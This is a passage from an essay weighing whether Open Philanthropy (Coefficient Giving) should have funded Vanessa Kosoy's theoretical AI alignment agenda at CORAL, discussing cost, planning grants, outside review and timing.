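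The argument for funding the agenda starts from Open Philanthropy's own view of the problem. In the 2025 call it said it was "extremely far from certain" that existing research directions would be enough to make superintelligent AI safe, and it thought people had put little effort into the problem relative to its importance. A funder that believes this should pay for some approaches that don't depend on the usual assumptions. Kosoy's approach is one of the few with a long published record, a list of open problems and a team already working on them.

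Supporting CORAL would have cost Coefficient Giving little relative to its budget. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all causes, and CORAL's annual spending was about 0.04% of that. With this support, CORAL could have offered a mathematician several years of secure work instead of appealing on Manifund for a single year's salary. People take a long time to train for this research, so if the agenda turns out to matter, funding that arrives in five years can't make up for the years in which someone could have been learning it.

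Kosoy also argued that slowing AI down would make theory more valuable. She told Petillo that successful regulation would only buy time, and that people would then need a way to use that time. Funders who pay for efforts to delay dangerous AI therefore have a reason to support work that would benefit from the delay. This weakens the claim that anyone with short timelines should ignore slow research, though it doesn't make her theory the best candidate for support.

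The strongest argument against staying out is that Open Philanthropy could have offered something short of full support. It was willing to consider planning grants of three or six months for new plans to align superintelligence, and three months at CORAL's rate of spending would have cost about $100,000. In that time, Open Philanthropy could have asked two or three learning theorists to review the papers and say separately whether the theorems were correct, whether they were new and whether they could ever apply to a system that acts in the real world. Academics can answer the first two questions with some confidence. The third depends more on judgement, but Open Philanthropy's own views would have been most useful there.

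Before 2024 it was reasonable not to fund the agenda, because the work was hard to review and other funders were paying for Kosoy's time. The decision became harder to defend after ARIA's reviewers chose the group and its results appeared in standard papers, provided that Kosoy or ALTER had asked for money. Even then, the sensible next step was a proper outside review and a short grant. Multi-year support would have made sense only if the reviewers could explain how the mathematics might eventually apply to real AI systems.
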